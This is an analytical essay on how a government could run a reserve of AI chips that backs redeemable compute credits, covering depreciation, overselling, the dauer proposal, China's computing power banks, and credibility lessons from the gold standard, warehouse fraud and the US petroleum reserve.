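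A queue keeps all credits identical, but their value depends on the holder's place in line. If an hour loses 30 percent of its value each year, the last holder in a twelve-month queue gets an hour worth 70 percent of its January value. The average loss is about 16 percent. In a shortage the loss could be far larger, since a laboratory may need the result before a competitor gets it. Letting every holder redeem a twelfth of their credits each month wouldn't help much either. Our laboratory would get 833 of its 10,000 hours in January, enough to run its 100 machines for about eight hours.

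In an auction, holders bid credits for slots. If all 78.84 million credits competed for January, an hour would cost 12 credits. Some holders would probably wait for a cheaper month, so the price should be lower. The machines would tend to go to the most urgent jobs, although a rich holder could outbid someone with a more urgent job. A credit would also no longer guarantee an hour.

Cash settlement moves the risk to the issuer's budget. Paying out the 72.27 million unmet credits would cost $170 million at $2.35 an hour, or $340 million if the shortage doubled the rental price. The reserve's 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million at $30,000 each, so the payout could exceed the price of the whole reserve. Holders might still find no machines to rent. Tom's Hardware's *China provides computing vouchers for AI startups to train large language models* reports that an analyst sees the same limit in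 Chinese vouchers.

The issuer could hedge its bill with the compute futures described earlier. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced another plan for cash-settled futures in September 2026. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) designs a similar contract for the tokens that models produce, based on electricity futures, which specify a delivery period as dated credits do.

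For a public reserve, dated credits look like the best starting point because they are the only one of the four that prevents overselling. The operator could auction hours that holders don't book, and pay cash only when machines fail.

### What happens as the chips age?

The operator can keep a chip working, but an hour of its computing time loses value as better chips become available. If that value falls by 30 percent a year, it halves in about 1.9 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.7) and drops to 34 percent of the original after three years and 17 percent after five.

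Thirty percent a year is a reasonable planning figure for how fast the reserve's chips lose value. Compute per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, so the cost of a fixed amount of compute falls by 24 to 29 percent a year. A reply to the LessWrong post *The case for chip backed dollars* puts the loss at more than 20 percent a year but gives no source.

Chips can stay useful for years after their launch, though they may lose much of their earning power. In *AI*, a 2025 newsletter article on GPU-backed tokens, Sokolin notes that Nvidia launched the A100 in mid-2020 and replaced it with the H100 two years later. Some providers still rented out A100s in 2025, for as little as $0.66 an hour, compared with about $1.80 for an H100 on a long contract.

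Values can also rise, though, as H100 rents did over the winter of 2025–26. Budget GPUs on Vast.ai, an online marketplace, had rented for $0.15 an hour for six months before the price jumped 90 percent in two weeks in May 2026. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) links the jump to new software for mining a cryptocurrency called Pearl, but says general demand for AI may also have contributed. A holder who expects a steady decline will redeem early, but a sudden rise gives all holders a reason to redeem at the same time.

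The resale price of a chip should fall faster than its rent, because each year also uses up part of its working life. Suppose a chip earns rent for five years, the rent falls 30 percent a year, and running costs and interest are zero. After one year, the rent is 70 percent of its original level, but the remaining income is 64 percent of the original total. After two years, the remaining income is 39 percent of that total, so a chip that cost $30,000 new would sell for about $11,600. Running costs would lower the resale price, and a shortage could raise it.

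An issuer must therefore decide who bears the loss in value as the hardware ages. If a credit promises an hour on an H100, the holder bears it. The issuer could instead promise constant value by giving holders more hours each year. If the value of an hour fell by 30 percent a year, holders would need 43 percent more hours each year to offset it (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If nobody redeemed, the original 78.84 million credits would become 113 million after one year and 230 million after three.

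To deliver the extra 34 million hours in the second year, the reserve would need about 4,290 more chips of the same type. If chip prices had also fallen 30 percent, these would cost $21,000 each, or $90 million in total. That is 30 percent of the reserve's original price, so the government would bear the depreciation. It could cover some of that cost with proceeds from the original sale of credits or rent on unclaimed hours.

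### Charging for storage

Custodians of gold also have to recover their costs. *The Fungible Reserve Standard* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical standard for doing this with digital tokens that represent stored goods. Tan, Meng and colleagues work at Matrixdock, which turns physical assets into tokens. An issuer could adopt the standard, but nobody seems to have applied it to computing hours.

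The basic rule is

S × q = R

where S is the number of tokens, q is the amount of the asset behind each token, and R is the total reserve. Suppose a vault holds 1,000 ounces of gold behind 1,000 tokens and costs 1 percent a year. After one year, q falls to 0.99 ounces. The gold is all still there, so the issuer creates 10.1 new tokens, which represent ten ounces, and uses them to pay the vault. Each holder has the same number of tokens as before, but each token represents slightly less gold.

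This is more transparent than a subsidy from the issuer, which might stop without warning. But the rule treats R as fixed between deposits and withdrawals, while a compute reserve loses hours continuously. If each chip in the example lasts five years, the reserve can supply 394 million hours over its life. After an idle year, it can supply only 315 million. If the issuer had sold a credit for every lifetime hour, q would have fallen to 0.8, before any charge for electricity or staff.

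Tan and colleagues also assume costs of 2 percent a year or less, so they can subtract the same amount each day instead of compounding. This makes little difference at low rates but a large one at 30 percent. At that rate, with no reset, q reaches zero after three years and four months, when an hour that lost 30 percent of its value each year would still be worth about 30 percent of the original.

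The standard also fits chips poorly because it is for assets that cost money to hold and produce no income. Chips can be rented out, and their loss of value depends on the next generation of hardware, whose release date no custodian controls. A compute reserve could still adopt the practice of publishing its charges in advance, perhaps as a fee the holder pays at redemption.

Renting out the chips could cover much of the reserve's cost. Sastry and colleagues describe a different compute reserve, which would hold back chips to slow AI development and release them to speed it up, much as a central bank adjusts the money supply. They suggest using the chips in the meantime for work that doesn't accelerate AI, so that the money spent on them isn't wasted. A reserve that had sold redeemable credits couldn't hold chips back like this without breaking its promises to credit holders.

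### The dauer, an hour used as money

The most detailed proposal for redeemable compute is Gelfond's *Increasing Value From Compute*. He filed for a patent on the idea in 2012, described it in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2013, and published the full design in 2026. Large cloud companies would issue a currency called the dauer, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A holder could exchange one dauer at any time for an hour on a benchmark computer, usually the company's most popular offering when the currency launches. Dauers would never expire, and people could trade them freely or spend them in shops.

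Gelfond deals with ageing in three ways. The company pays holders "bonus dauers" at a rate it sets after watching the market. It can buy dauers back to support their price. It also occasionally moves the benchmark to a more valuable computer, after long notice. When demand for computing is low, the company might charge only 0.8 dauers an hour to attract customers, but Gelfond advises against ever charging more than one because holders would see that as a devaluation.

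The company profits most if people hold their dauers without redeeming them. Suppose holders redeem 1 percent of all dauers each month. The hypothetical reserve, which supplies 6.57 million hours a month, could then support 657 million dauers. If monthly redemptions rose to 5 percent, the reserve could meet only a fifth of them. The machines would supply 394 million hours over a five-year life, so the company could never redeem all 657 million dauers.

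Gelfond would have the company publish the number of dauers outstanding so people could compare it with the company's capacity. He would allow that number to exceed the lifetime supply of hours, provided the company keeps a dedicated fund to buy back the excess. In this example the excess is 263 million dauers, so at $2.35 each the fund would need about $620 million, twice the price of the machines.

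During a shortage, Gelfond would offer extra dauers to holders who agreed to wait. He would let the company halt redemption only in an extraordinary event, such as an attack on much of its cloud. In a comment under his paper, a reader objects that a bank is in a run when it pays depositors more not to withdraw.

Offering holders a bonus to wait can work when only a few of them have to, as when airlines pay passengers to give up seats on overbooked flights. It works badly when most holders want their hours. In the January example, a 5 percent bonus for waiting a month would create 3.6 million new claims, more than half of February's supply. If the company had to offer more than about 9 percent a month, the backlog would grow even with every machine in use.

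Gelfond argues that traders would also support the currency by buying cheap dauers and redeeming them for computing time that would otherwise go unused. This should work when machines are idle, but in a shortage there are no idle machines. Dated credits would avoid the problem, but they would make poor money because a March dauer and a June dauer would trade at different prices.

Gelfond's best argument is that a cloud company that borrows dollars to build data centres still owes the same dollars if rents collapse, whereas if it issues dauers, the value of what it owes falls along with the value of its machines. This protects the company, but as the reader commented, it passes the loss to people who thought they had a stable store of value. The match is also only in price, so a company can own machines worth as much as its dauers and still be unable to deliver all the hours this month.

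Another objection in the same comment is that the issuer would control the benchmark, the bonus rate and the supply. Airlines have similar powers over their frequent-flyer miles and, as Gelfond acknowledges, have repeatedly devalued them. Competition hasn't restrained the airlines much, though Gelfond thinks it would restrain cloud companies. A government issuer would also be tempted to devalue its credits, and would need a credible way to commit not to.

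Smaller projects have tried to define similar tokens. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019) outlines a protocol in which a user destroys one kind of token to create another that pays for computing tasks. If the median price of a computing token were two tokens of the first kind, destroying 100 of those would create 50 computing tokens. The protocol holds no machines in reserve, so computing tokens are useful only while other people accept them as payment for doing the work.

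*Idea*, a self-described "unpolished" note on a GPU-backed token, compares three promises an issuer could make: a fixed amount of computing, one dollar's worth of computing, or a million tokens from a benchmark model. Under the first, the token's value would rise and fall with the price of compute, so the note suggests calling it a "compute credit" instead of a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a fixed value). In one version of the plan, a company would buy the GPUs and issue tokens against them, which is close to the reserve described here but with a private owner.

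### Has any state come close?

South Korea's government has almost as many accelerators as the hypothetical reserve. According to the OECD, it owns 6,120 of the 7,656 B200s that NHN Cloud runs and has an allocation of 2,296 of Naver Cloud's 3,056 H200s, for a total of about 8,400. But its programme doesn't appear to issue tradable credits.

China is trying something closer to the credits, using companies' hardware. In 2026 its industry ministry began to promote "computing power banks", where companies deposit idle capacity and withdraw it later, as China Daily's *China explores ‘token banks’ for SMEs* reports. The first bank began a trial in May 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, according to AFPBB News' *中小企業のAI活用を支える「算力サービス」*. A researcher quoted by 聯合新聞網 says that companies could also earn money from their deposits, withdraw capacity in other regions and apply for an overdraft.

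Such a bank passes hours from one company to another rather than storing them. If company A deposits 10,000 hours in January, the bank lets company B use A's machines that month. When A withdraws 10,000 hours in June, they have to come from company C's machines. This works if companies are busy at different times. If everyone is busy in June, the bank has A's deposit on its books but no machines to offer. An overdraft would make the shortage worse because it would let a company withdraw hours it never deposited.

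China may have enough spare capacity to hide this problem for now. AFPBB News reports that some Chinese AI computing centres use less than 30 percent of their capacity. A successful trial under these conditions would show that the bank can find users for idle machines, but not what happens in a shortage. An executive at the chip designer Hygon told 聯合新聞網 that a bank needs a common measure for different companies' hardware before idle capacity can circulate.

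By November 2026, the computing exchange in Xiong'an had connected 54 pools of computing capacity in 20 provinces and handled more than 900 million yuan (roughly $130 million) in trades, according to 央广网's *雄安新区正式纳入国家算力互联互通体系* (2026), a report on the Chinese state broadcaster's website. That total covers all purchases on the platform, so it doesn't measure how many hours companies have deposited in the bank.

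*The case for chip backed dollars* proposes a more direct role for the US government. Approved private companies called Server Banks would supply the money, and the government would use it to order chips in bulk. Each new "chip-dollar" would be a receipt for hardware at a Server Bank, and its holder would receive a dividend from the income the chips earned. The holder could also, in theory, withdraw a chip from the bank.

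A claim on a chip doesn't expire like an unused hour of computing, because the bank can hand over the chip later, but the chip still loses value as it ages. In the post's example, $200 of chip-dollars earns a 5 percent dividend, or $10, in a year. If the chips lose 20 percent of their value that year, the backing falls by $40. The Server Bank must then add more chips or let the chip-dollar fall below a dollar. The author doesn't explain who would pay, and a commenter asks why the scheme needs the government.

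| Scheme | Owner of the hardware | What a holder can claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean public GPUs | Government | No tradable claim | Government programme |
| Computing power bank | Many companies and data centres | Hours from the pool | Trial |
| Chip-dollar | Server Banks | A chip, plus a dividend | Proposal |
| Dauer | One cloud company | An hour on a benchmark machine | Proposal |

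A government could combine South Korea's hardware with Gelfond's transferable hours and add delivery dates. There is no obvious technical barrier, since cloud companies already book and meter machines by the hour. It is less clear why a government would prefer this to ordinary grants of computing time. Researchers could sell hours they no longer need to others who need them, but people who never run a job could also profit from the research subsidy.

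### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on a podcast in May 2024 that "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024). Each person would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot notes that he gave no further detail, so it isn't clear who would own the machines or what would happen if too many people wanted to use their shares at once.

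The hypothetical reserve would be far too small to supply every American adult. Divided among roughly 270 million people, it would give each about 18 minutes of H100 time a year. Giving every adult one hour a day would take about 12.5 million H100s, which would cost $375 billion at $30,000 each, before buildings and power. At $2.35 an hour, each person's daily hour would be worth about $860 over a year. A year later, if the value of an hour had fallen 30 percent, the same share would be worth about $600.

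Altman's word "slice" could mean a fixed percentage instead of a fixed number of hours. A percentage would give its holder more compute as the owner added machines or replaced them with better ones, so it would resemble a share in the company. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes him as later preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". Weeks objects that such private schemes would make people dependent on companies, and argues that redistribution should come from legislation and progressive taxes.

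Most people have little use for raw computing time and would probably sell it. For them, universal basic compute would be a cash income that rose and fell with GPU rental prices. It would be worth more than a fixed payment if AI made compute very valuable, which is probably when people who had lost their jobs would need it most. But it would pay less if there were a glut of compute, and a person who needs to pay rent may not want that risk.

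### Promises of dollars

USD.AI is a private lending product already in operation. Its two tokens don't entitle holders to GPU time, so it isn't a compute currency, though it sounds like one. Sokolin explains that USDai is meant to stay at one dollar, while sUSDai pays a return from GPU revenue. Investors' money is lent to companies that own GPUs, with the GPUs as collateral. In August 2025, the project had $50 million in deposits and paid about 8 percent a year, with a target of 15 percent.

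The investors therefore don't face the problem of lost hours directly, but they depend on borrowers earning enough from their chips to repay. Suppose a borrower takes a $21,000 loan against a $30,000 chip. Using the resale values calculated earlier, the chip is worth about $19,200 after one year, so the borrower must have repaid at least $1,800 by then to keep the loan fully covered. By the end of the second year, total repayments must reach at least $9,400. Sokolin warns that a large supply of new chips could also lower rents, reducing borrowers' income just as their collateral lost value.

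*Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the phrase "compute-dollar" for a trade policy that involves no reserve of chips. The United States would license exports of its best AI chips only to countries that agreed to charge for AI services in dollars or dollar-backed stablecoins. If a company in Abu Dhabi used American chips to provide medical diagnoses to a hospital in Berlin, the hospital would have to pay in dollars.

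CSIS models its proposal on the 1974 US arrangement with Saudi Arabia that helped tie the oil trade to the dollar. It argues that a similar rule for AI would sustain demand for dollars and US government debt, which would lower the government's borrowing costs. It estimates that a $10 billion investment in data centres could produce $50 billion to $100 billion in exports a year, but doesn't show how it reached those figures. When CSIS made the proposal, the US chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates contained no such rule.

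The hospital's dollars would carry no right to any computing time. A shortage of chips could raise the price of the diagnoses, but it couldn't cause a run on a reserve.

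## What makes a fixed physical reserve credible?

A laboratory will pay full price for a redeemable credit only if it believes that the machines in the reserve exist, that nobody else has a claim on them, that they will work when needed, and that the government will honour the credit even when breaking its word would be convenient. No government appears to have tested a compute reserve against all four conditions. The evidence comes instead from reserves of oil, gold and industrial metal, several of which failed to meet at least one condition.

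### What does "fixed" mean?

A government that promises a fixed reserve could mean a fixed number of chips, a fixed capacity in FLOP per second, or a fixed share of the world's compute, and these promises diverge greatly over ten years.

Suppose the reserve starts with the 10,000 H100s of the last section, bought for $300 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the reserve begins with 0.05 percent of the world's total. The calculation also needs four assumptions about the future:

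- World compute doubles every year. That is slower than recent growth, since Epoch AI thinks the total tripled in 2025.
- A dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year, roughly as it has in the past.
- The best chip costs 20 percent more each year and therefore does 56 percent more work (1.2 × 1.3). Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, according to Epoch AI, which is about the same rate.
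- Chips last five years, and the government replaces them with the newest model.

| What stays fixed | Chips in year ten | Capacity in H100s | Share of world compute | Spending after the first purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 854,000 | 0.004% | $2.6 billion |
| Capacity | About 120 | 10,000 | 0.00005% | $0.1 billion |
| Share of world compute | About 200,000 | 10.2 million | 0.05% | $32 billion |

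Keeping the reserve's capacity fixed is cheap. Replacements cost the government about $81 million in year five and $22 million in year ten, when the whole reserve is about 120 chips. Keeping the number of chips fixed instead costs $746 million in year five and $1.86 billion in year ten. This raises capacity 85-fold, but the reserve's share of world compute still falls to a twelfth of what it was.

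To hold its share, the government has to buy chips every year, and the annual cost rises from $231 million in the first year to $11.5 billion in the tenth. The cost also depends on how much everyone else buys. If world compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the tenth year alone would cost the government about $190 billion. By the same arithmetic, the world would then be spending $380 trillion a year on chips, about three times its present economic output, so growth has to slow long before that. Even if world compute only doubled each year, world spending on chips would reach $23 trillion a year. A fixed share would therefore probably cost less than the table suggests, but nobody could say how much less when the government made the promise.

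A reserve defined as a share of total compute also needs an agreed way to measure that total. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025. The same 10,000 chips were therefore 0.05 percent of the total sold but possibly 0.08 percent of the total in use. A government that had fallen behind its target could appear to catch up by switching to the smaller total.

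Defining the reserve as a fixed number of accelerators, such as 10,000, leaves a different loophole, because the government could buy the cheapest ones on sale or never replace old ones. A credit that promises an H100-hour needs only fixed capacity behind it, and at these prices a government could not easily blame a lack of money if it let that capacity lapse. But emergency planners and researchers need a reserve that keeps up with current models, which requires repeated budget decisions. It seems safer to guarantee the fixed capacity in law and to promise growth only as far ahead as money is committed.

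### Are the chips there?

In March 2023 the London Metal Exchange, the main market for industrial metals, cancelled nine warrants for nickel in a Rotterdam warehouse. A warrant gives its holder ownership of a particular lot. These nine were supposed to cover 54 tonnes of nickel, but the bags reportedly contained stones. That was only about 0.14 percent of the nickel in the exchange's system, but it showed that traders could buy and sell a warrant without anyone looking inside the bags. The exchange ordered its warehouses to inspect the rest.

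A chip is easier to check than a bag of nickel because an auditor can test it by running it. The auditor would choose which machines to inspect from a list of serial numbers, so that the operator couldn't show only the good ones. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing or fake, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 14 were, the same proportion as in the nickel case, the chance would fall to about 35 percent, and the auditor would have to test about 1,900 chips to raise it back to 95 percent. A gap that small would hardly affect delivery, since the reserve already allows 10 percent for breakdowns, but it might still damage confidence, as it did in the nickel case.

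Serial numbers can be copied, so the auditor should also make the machines run a calculation whose answer it already knows. Testing every chip at all sites at once would stop the operator from moving machines between visits. An hour-long test each month would use 120,000 accelerator-hours a year, or 0.15 percent of the reserve's supply. The operator could still cheat by sending the test to rented machines elsewhere, but the location checks described earlier would make this harder.

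Official records are a poor substitute for these tests. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

### Has someone else been promised the same chips?

In 2014, banks and traders learned that a private company had pledged the same aluminium, alumina and copper at the Chinese port of Qingdao to several lenders, using more than one set of warehouse receipts for a single lot. Citic Resources, a Hong Kong-listed trader, reported that about 123,000 of the 223,000 tonnes of alumina it stored there were missing. Before the scheme collapsed, an inspector sent by one lender could have found the right quantity of metal at the port without discovering that it was also pledged to others.

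Chips could likewise be promised to several parties at once. Suppose a reserve holds 10,000 chips. The government sells credits for every hour the reserve can supply, the operator borrows $210 million against the chips, and a defence agency has first call on 6,000 of them. An auditor for each claimant could count 10,000 working chips and honestly report no problem, because each checked only that the chips existed, not whether anyone else had a claim on them.

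An audit of exclusivity therefore has to examine the claims as well as the hardware. The simplest method is one public register that lists every claim against each machine's serial number, with a rule that unlisted claims are void. It should cover claims on computing hours as well as on ownership, because a government can oversell time without mortgaging a machine. The register would also need to include the government's own emergency rights, which officials might not think of as claims.

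### Could the reserve deliver?

Chips need power, cooling, a fast network, staff, spare parts and software, and a shortage of any one can idle the rest. If each of the six is available 98 percent of the time and they fail independently, all six are available at once only 89 percent of the time. Some shortages are more predictable. The 10,000 H100s draw 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If the utility guarantees only 10 megawatts, the reserve can run 8,000 of them, and a month's credits are oversold by a quarter even though every chip is present and unpledged.

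Even companies in a hurry need time to get new chips running, which explains the gap between compute sold and compute in use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by late that year.

Blockworks' *The ancient future of finance*, an article on Gelfond's currency, compares large cloud companies with a government that can always print the dollars it owes, and suggests that they should always be able to produce the compute they owe. That would be true only of a company with spare machines and spare power, because equipment such as electrical transformers can't be produced on demand in a shortage the way banknotes can.

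Software and spare parts may be the weakest point over time. The supplier writes the programs that make its chips usable and could stop updating them. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips usually account for less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction, so by then most of the supplier's customers will be more concerned with newer machines. A government outside the United States would also have to consider whether export rules could cut off repairs. It could stock spare parts and get a long support contract, but neither would help much if the supplier's government forbade the supplier to honor the contract.

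The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve shows how far a reserve's published quantity can differ from what it can deliver. In late November 2026 it held 270.5 million barrels of crude, or 38 percent of its authorised capacity of 714 million, in about 60 underground salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. The oil-industry executive Mike Sommers says the reserve must be at least 20 percent full to operate, according to *US emergency oil stockpile tumbles to lowest since the Reagan administration* (Egan, 2026), which would leave about 128 million barrels usable. But Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* reports that many people suspect the reserve is already at or near its operating minimum, which would leave almost none usable. The caverns also empty more slowly as the level falls.

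The best test of delivery is an unannounced drill. A trustee would demand, say, 1,000 linked machines within 24 hours, run a real job on them and publish how many of the promised compute hours the reserve delivered. Because the drill would test power, staff and software together, it would reveal problems that counting chips would miss.

### Why would a government break its promise?

A reserve could pass all of these tests and still fail credit holders if the government, perhaps with good intentions, issued too many credits, seized the machines or suspended redemption. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government that always does what is best at the time can end up with worse results than one bound by a fixed rule.

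In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect them. People build there anyway because they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be sensible. In another, a government that has promised patent protection is tempted to withdraw it once an invention exists, because the public would gain if everyone could copy the invention freely. But if inventors expected the government to cancel their patents, fewer of them would invent anything.

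In the formal version, the government sets a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. Society's welfare is S. When the time comes to choose π₂, x₁ has already happened, so the government picks the π₂ for which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan, seen from the beginning, would set this sum plus another term equal to zero:

(∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

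The extra term measures how expectations of the later policy change what people do beforehand. The later government leaves this term out because its policy can no longer affect the past. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result was surprising because the problem arises even with identical households, no greedy ruler and no conflict of interests.

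For a compute reserve, x₁ is the laboratory's decision to buy credits and plan a project around them, and π₂ is the government's decision to honour them. Suppose an hour of compute will rent for either $1.50 or $3.20 next year, with equal probability, so it is worth $2.35 on average. If buyers trust the government to honour the credits, it can sell 78.84 million of them for $185 million. If they expect it to suspend redemption whenever compute is expensive, a credit is worth only $0.75 (half of $1.50) and the sale raises $59 million. But the government then keeps the expensive hours, which are worth $126 million on average, so its total is again $185 million.

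The freedom to suspend has therefore earned it nothing, because the buyers expected suspensions. The sum also leaves out the loss of some worthwhile projects, which never start because a laboratory won't hire a team or prepare data for hours it can't rely on.

Issuing too many credits resembles inflation, Kydland and Prescott's best-known example. A government can reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. But people learn to expect it, and the result is high inflation with no less unemployment. Similarly, if a government issued extra credits to raise money, buyers would have expected it and would already be paying less for credits.

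### Gold with an escape clause

The gold standard was the longest-running attempt to bind governments in this way. Each country fixed the price of gold in its own currency and promised to exchange notes for gold at that price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that in the leading countries it was understood that a government could suspend this promise in a major war, provided it returned to the old price after the war and a period of adjustment.

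| Suspension | War ended | Return to gold | Wait after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1797 | 1815 | 1821 | 6 years |
| United States, 1862 | 1865 | 1879 | 14 years |
| Britain, 1914 | 1918 | 1925 | 7 years |

All three returns were at the pre-war price, and none was easy. In 1797 people expected the suspension to last a few months. The Bank of England asked for one postponement after another, including several after the fighting had stopped, which Bordo and Kydland regard as breaches of the rule. The American law that set the date for resumption passed Congress in 1875 by a majority of one, though a historian whom Bordo and Kydland cite thinks a different result in the 1876 election would have changed only the date. Britain's return in 1925 came with painful deflation, and it left gold for good in 1931.

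Because Britain had kept its promise to exchange pounds for gold, people expected it to do so again, and private money flowed into London rather than out during the financial scares of 1890 and 1907. If holders of compute credits had the same confidence, they would wait out a shortage. Without it, they would all redeem at once and cause the failure they feared.

An escape clause for compute, however, has to be limited to weeks or months, because compute credits lose value during a suspension. Someone who held a British banknote from 1797 to 1821 eventually got the full weight of gold. At the rate of depreciation assumed earlier, a compute credit would be worth about 12 percent of its original value after a six-year suspension, and the machines behind it would have worn out.

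After the Second World War the United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. By 1971 it held roughly $10 billion of gold at that price, while foreign governments held dollar claims several times as large. On 15 August President Nixon announced that he would suspend these sales "temporarily". The government devalued the dollar to $38 an ounce that December and to $42.22 in 1973, but never resumed the sales. Bordo and Kydland leave this period out of their survey because they consider it too far removed from the original rule.

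The US government held real gold and could have delivered it, but it had allowed too many claims on that gold. Pressure to suspend convertibility grew until the government did so with a single announcement. The suspension had no end date, and no stated condition would end it. Kydland and Wynne point out in *Alternative Monetary Constitutions and the Quest for Price Stability* that paper money without gold behind it has since left policymakers with more discretion.

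Small technical changes can also break a promise. The United States first valued gold at 15 times its weight in silver. After the market ratio moved to about 15½, Congress changed the official ratio to 16 in the 1830s, and gold replaced silver in circulation. Bordo and Kydland can't tell whether Congress overshot by mistake or on purpose. One account they cite holds that President Jackson's supporters wanted gold coins to displace the notes of a bank they disliked. When a reserve replaces H100s with newer chips, holders will likewise ask who gains from the exchange rate, because it depends, as explained earlier, on whether the issuer compares the chips' speed or their rent. The terms should therefore specify the conversion method before anyone buys a credit.

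### How the petroleum reserve shrank

The petroleum reserve depends on the government leaving the oil alone until an emergency, although the government has not promised to redeem anything with it. Congress created the reserve after the oil embargo of 1973. The International Energy Agency's treaty requires members to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports, and the United States chose to meet this requirement with a large store under the president's control.

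For decades, presidents used the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve sparingly. The three emergency releases before 2022, in 1991, 2005 and 2011, averaged about 20 million barrels, according to The Dispatch's *Rethinking the role of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Biden administration announced a release of 180 million barrels. The reserve fell to 347 million barrels in mid-2023 and had recovered only to 410 million by November 2025, when filling it completely would have cost more than $18 billion.

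The war with Iran that began in February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the Trump administration pledged to release up to 172 million barrels from the US oil reserve. UA.News' *US oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982* reports that the reserve had fallen 34 percent in the year to 27 November. Refilling it would now cost about $26 billion at the November 2025 price per barrel.

This record includes two kinds of withdrawal. An analyst quoted by Egan credits the 2026 releases, together with those of other governments and lower Chinese exports, with preventing oil at $150 a barrel. If he is right, the reserve served its purpose. The damaging withdrawals were the smaller sales that both parties made over the previous decade to raise money for other purposes, which Bob McNally of the consultancy Rapidan Energy describes in Scripps News. Those sales left less oil in the reserve when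 the war came. The distinction between the two kinds is hard to enforce because petrol prices matter to voters. Trump criticised Biden for draining the reserve before the 2022 midterm elections, and his own administration drained it faster before the 2026 midterms.

A compute reserve would tempt officials even more than an oil reserve, because its use is harder to see. When a government sells oil from its reserve, the stock shrinks and the published figures show it. If a ministry borrows the compute reserve's chips for a month, the chips are all still there afterwards, but the hours it used can't be recovered. But if credit holders already own those hours, several thousand people have a reason to complain, which is a safeguard the oil reserve lacks.

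### Which remedies would help?

A legal limit is the most direct protection against issuing too many credits. Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue £14 million of notes without gold behind them and required gold for every note beyond that. A law could similarly require full backing for compute credits, and the registry could refuse to create any credit without it. A later legislature could repeal that law. Before 1914, Sweden made such changes harder by requiring its parliament to pass any change to the gold rules twice, with an election in between.

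Independent trustees could own the machines for the holders and approve new credits only after a successful test. Their independence would have limits. The Bank of England was a private company in 1797, but it stopped redeeming its notes in gold when the government allowed it to. Trustees are probably more useful against quiet abuses, such as lending out chips or delaying replacements, than against a government determined to break the reserve's rules.

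Splitting custody serves a similar purpose. The 1844 Act separated the department of the Bank that issued notes from the department that did ordinary banking. A compute reserve could go further, with one body keeping the register, another owning the chips and a third running them, so that at least two would have to collude to oversell. None of this prevents seizure, because the same police could act against all three. Putting some of the machines in another country would help, but that country's government could then seize them.

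Published tests cost little, and they would have caught the stones that were stored as nickel in a Rotterdam warehouse. They do little against a government that openly breaks its promise. The United States has published weekly figures on its petroleum reserve since 1982, but this did not stop the government from drawing the reserve down.

Having to compensate holders reduces the government's incentive to suspend redemption when rents are high. In the earlier example, suspending redemption when rents reach $3.20 saves the government $3.20 an hour. If it has to pay holders $3.20 for every hour it withholds, it gains only if the hour is worth more to it than the market price, as it might be in a real emergency. Compensation therefore helps to deter suspensions for convenience while still allowing them in emergencies, even if the rules don't define an emergency perfectly.

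The money to compensate holders has to be outside the government's control before any machines are taken. Taking 6,000 machines for 90 days would withhold about 11.7 million hours. At $4.70 per hour, twice the March 2026 rental price, the trustees would need a fund of about $55 million, which is less than a fifth of the chips' original price. Holders might still be unable to find compute to rent with the cash, so the terms could let them choose extra hours later instead.

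A compensation fund held by trustees looks like the strongest of these remedies, provided that regular tests show when it has to pay. An issue limit is also worth having because it costs almost nothing. A new reserve would need both remedies more than an established one, since it has no reputation to lose.

### Leaving room for an emergency

A government could make a reserve so hard to redirect that it would be useless in a crisis. If every hour of computing time belonged to a credit holder, and changing that took two votes with an election between them, the machines would keep running research jobs through an epidemic or a war. Parliament's limit on British banknotes worked partly because the government relaxed it in the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866. Each time, the government let the Bank of England exceed the limit, the panic eased, and the Bank soon withdrew any extra notes.

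The petroleum reserve uses a milder version of the same idea. After hurricanes, it has usually lent companies a few million barrels and required them to return the oil later. A compute reserve can't recover used hours, but it can sell some hours on the condition that it may reclaim them before they are used. If the government wants to be able to reclaim 6,000 of its 10,000 machines, it could sell about 2.63 million of the 6.57 million hours in an average month as firm credits and the other 3.94 million as interruptible ones.

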